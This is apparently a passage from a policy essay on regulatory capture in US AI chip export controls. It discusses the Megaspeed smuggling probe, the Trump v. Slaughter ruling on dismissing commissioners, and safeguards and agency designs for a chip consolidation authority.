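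Unnamed people cited in Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US' probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case* said staff on the case also needed Kessler's approval before contacting Nvidia, but not before contacting any other company. This rule could have given Nvidia an advantage, or it could have been a way to control communication in a sensitive case.

Commerce says it followed proper procedure. One of its officials said Kessler did not tell agents to share information or meet Nvidia, according to IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe*. When the agents forwarded Teter's email, Kessler told them to follow the regulations. Nvidia says it contacted officials to provide information and seek guidance. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang testified on 3 December that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, according to Engadget's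 *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

Commerce's delay in restricting Megaspeed is harder to explain. It added the company to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the visit. EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Dec. 10 on Nvidia Chip Export Case* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had supported a listing for months. But he said Commerce "has the pen". RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), a critical commentary, quotes the remark and points out that the joint statement does not explain the delay.

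Bessent's defence of the other departments is incomplete. The committee that manages the Entity List can add a company by majority vote. Its members are Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and Treasury takes part where appropriate. If State, Defense and Treasury had all voted for a listing, they could have outvoted Commerce and Energy. It is unclear whether any of them called for a vote.

House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. The New York Times alleged that he tried to weaken restrictions in a way that could help a data-centre operator in Malaysia, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*. The operator is a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial company that Lutnick used to lead and his sons now run. These ties justify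 an investigation, but they do not prove that he acted on them.

The evidence from Megaspeed does not establish regulatory capture. Nvidia contacted the investigators, but nothing published so far shows that it asked them to drop the case or caused the transfer. Prosecutors often ask other agencies to pause their own work during a criminal investigation, which could also explain the transfer. The departments say that 17 people in six investigations have faced charges over chip smuggling under Trump, which does not suggest that the industry controls them. BIS's November rule on rented computing also hurt chip sales, although Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it.

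Better evidence may follow. In his opening statement at the hearing on 3 December, Senator Tim Scott said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those records might show what Nvidia wanted from Commerce, but Commerce's own records would be needed to show why it waited. Lutnick has agreed to testify on 10 December.

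### Presidents can now dismiss commissioners

Congress used to protect regulators from political pressure by limiting the president's power to dismiss them. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the president remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), it struck down the same protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. After *Seila Law*, a compute authority with one head would have lacked this protection, but a commission might still have had it.

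The Court closed most of that gap on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three and held that the President could dismiss Federal Trade Commission members without cause. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, so he must be able to remove the officials who use it. The dissenters said the decision upset more than a century of practice.

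The case directly concerned only one commission, but the Congressional Research Service expects it to affect dozens of others (*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). An agency uses executive power when it makes binding rules for private parties, decides cases against them or sues them, and a chip commission would do all three. The Court preserved removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history, and a new chip agency would have no similar history.

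The NRC had lost much of its independence before the ruling. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to submit important rules to the White House for review. In May he ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, as part of a plan to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. He also told it to weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. In June he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without citing a cause.

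The order restored some of the promotional purpose that Congress had separated from regulation in 1974. Reactor companies wanted faster approvals, but an order issued openly counts as presidential direction unless someone can show that the industry steered it away from the public interest.

A chip commission could still have members from both parties and decide by vote. But its members would know that the President could dismiss them over a vote he disliked, so staggered terms would no longer ensure much continuity. This weakens the main argument for a commission over a single head, who could act faster.

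The loss of independence may matter less than it seems, because independence does not reliably protect an agency from industry influence. Carpenter and Moss warn that companies may find it easier to weaken rules at an agency that has drifted away from Congress's control. A president with the power to dismiss any commissioner can also use it to remove one who is too close to Nvidia.

Congress can still restrain a commission through its procedures. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members for a decision, or more than a simple majority. For chips, Congress could require four of five votes to exempt a cluster, so three members from the President's party would need a vote from outside the party. If the President dismissed so many members that the commission could not vote, the statute should require every declared chip to stay where it was.

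### Safeguards that do not need independence

A single mission removes the conflict between promoting chip sales and restricting them. But an agency with one mission can still become too accommodating to the industry it regulates, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history shows. A compute authority would also recruit many of its engineers from the companies it regulated.

Overlapping agencies can catch one another's mistakes, but only if one can act when another does not. In the Megaspeed case, other departments apparently saw the problem and still waited for Commerce. A chip statute could let any two of State, Energy and Defense freeze a suspicious cluster for 30 days while the lead agency decided what to do. That would be safer than letting them grant exemptions, because a cluster frozen by mistake could be released later.

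Inspectors general are good at uncovering favours after the event, and did so at Davis-Besse and in Louisiana. But they cannot reverse a decision, and a president can remove them, as Trump did with about 17 in January 2025. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress proper notice, but did not reinstate them. Congress could also have its own Government Accountability Office check a sample of chips against the register. The office could report missing chips without any power to give owners orders, so *Slaughter* should not be an obstacle.

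Limits on job moves would address cases like that of the Louisiana inspector. Federal law already restricts officials' work on matters that affect a company with which they are negotiating for a job. A chip statute could add a two-year ban on joining a company whose clusters the official had inspected. Fewer people would apply, since many engineers who understand AI servers would expect to return to the industry. Paying more to those who accept the ban would be better than dropping it.

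Publishing decisions would make capture easier to prove or rule out. Export licences are largely confidential. The public learned how many chips Commerce had approved by 11 May 2026 only 192 days later, when a House committee chair released the records. A chip agency could publish each exemption with its reasons, whether staff had recommended it, and which companies had contacted senior officials about it. It would have to leave out exact locations and military details. If senior officials regularly overruled staff in favour of the same few companies, outsiders could see the pattern that Carpenter and Moss's test requires.

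International inspectors have the least reason to protect American companies. Chinese and American officials would each want to find any chips that the other government had overlooked. But inspectors can enforce only the rules their governments have agreed to. If both governments wanted generous exemptions for their own companies, they could write them into the treaty.

### How exposed each model would be

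| Model | Where industry could apply pressure | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons model | Commerce's rules and site decisions | State must approve the rules |
| Nuclear model, divided by site | Commerce for most private clusters, Energy and Defense for their own sites | No company could influence every site through one agency |
| Nuclear model, Energy lead | Laboratories that need new chips | Energy does not have Commerce's duty to promote exports |
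| Commerce lead | A Secretary who also promotes exports | A Senate-confirmed under secretary, if Congress required one |
| Compute authority | Engineers from industry, and the White House | One mission |

The chemical weapons model has the best built-in check on lenient rules because State must approve them, but State would have no say when Commerce decided that a particular cluster could stay where it was. Putting Commerce in charge would remove even that approval, so this option would need the most added safeguards. A compute authority would be the least exposed to industry influence at first, but that advantage could shrink as its staff came to depend on the companies for information and future jobs.

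Choosing Energy over Commerce would not remove the risk. In October 2025 Energy announced a partnership with Nvidia and Oracle to build a supercomputer with 100,000 Nvidia processors at Argonne National Laboratory. If Energy ran consolidation, it would be asking Nvidia for early access to new chips while deciding which of Nvidia's customers had to give up their chips. Even without a threat from Nvidia, officials could worry that a decision it disliked would delay Energy's own supply.

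Defense depends on AI developers as well as chip makers. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Any of these companies could warn that moving its chips would delay military work, and Defense might sincerely agree. Under the strict test, it would be very hard to tell whether the company had steered the department or given it accurate advice.

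The cloud company in Ohio could use the same argument. It might offer Defense a discount to use all 4,096 H100s instead of 2,048, then ask the department to claim an exemption for the whole hall. Publishing the number of exempt chips at each site would reveal too much, but the agency could give the figures to Congress every month. If Defense's share of the hall doubled just before the trucks were due, a committee could ask why.
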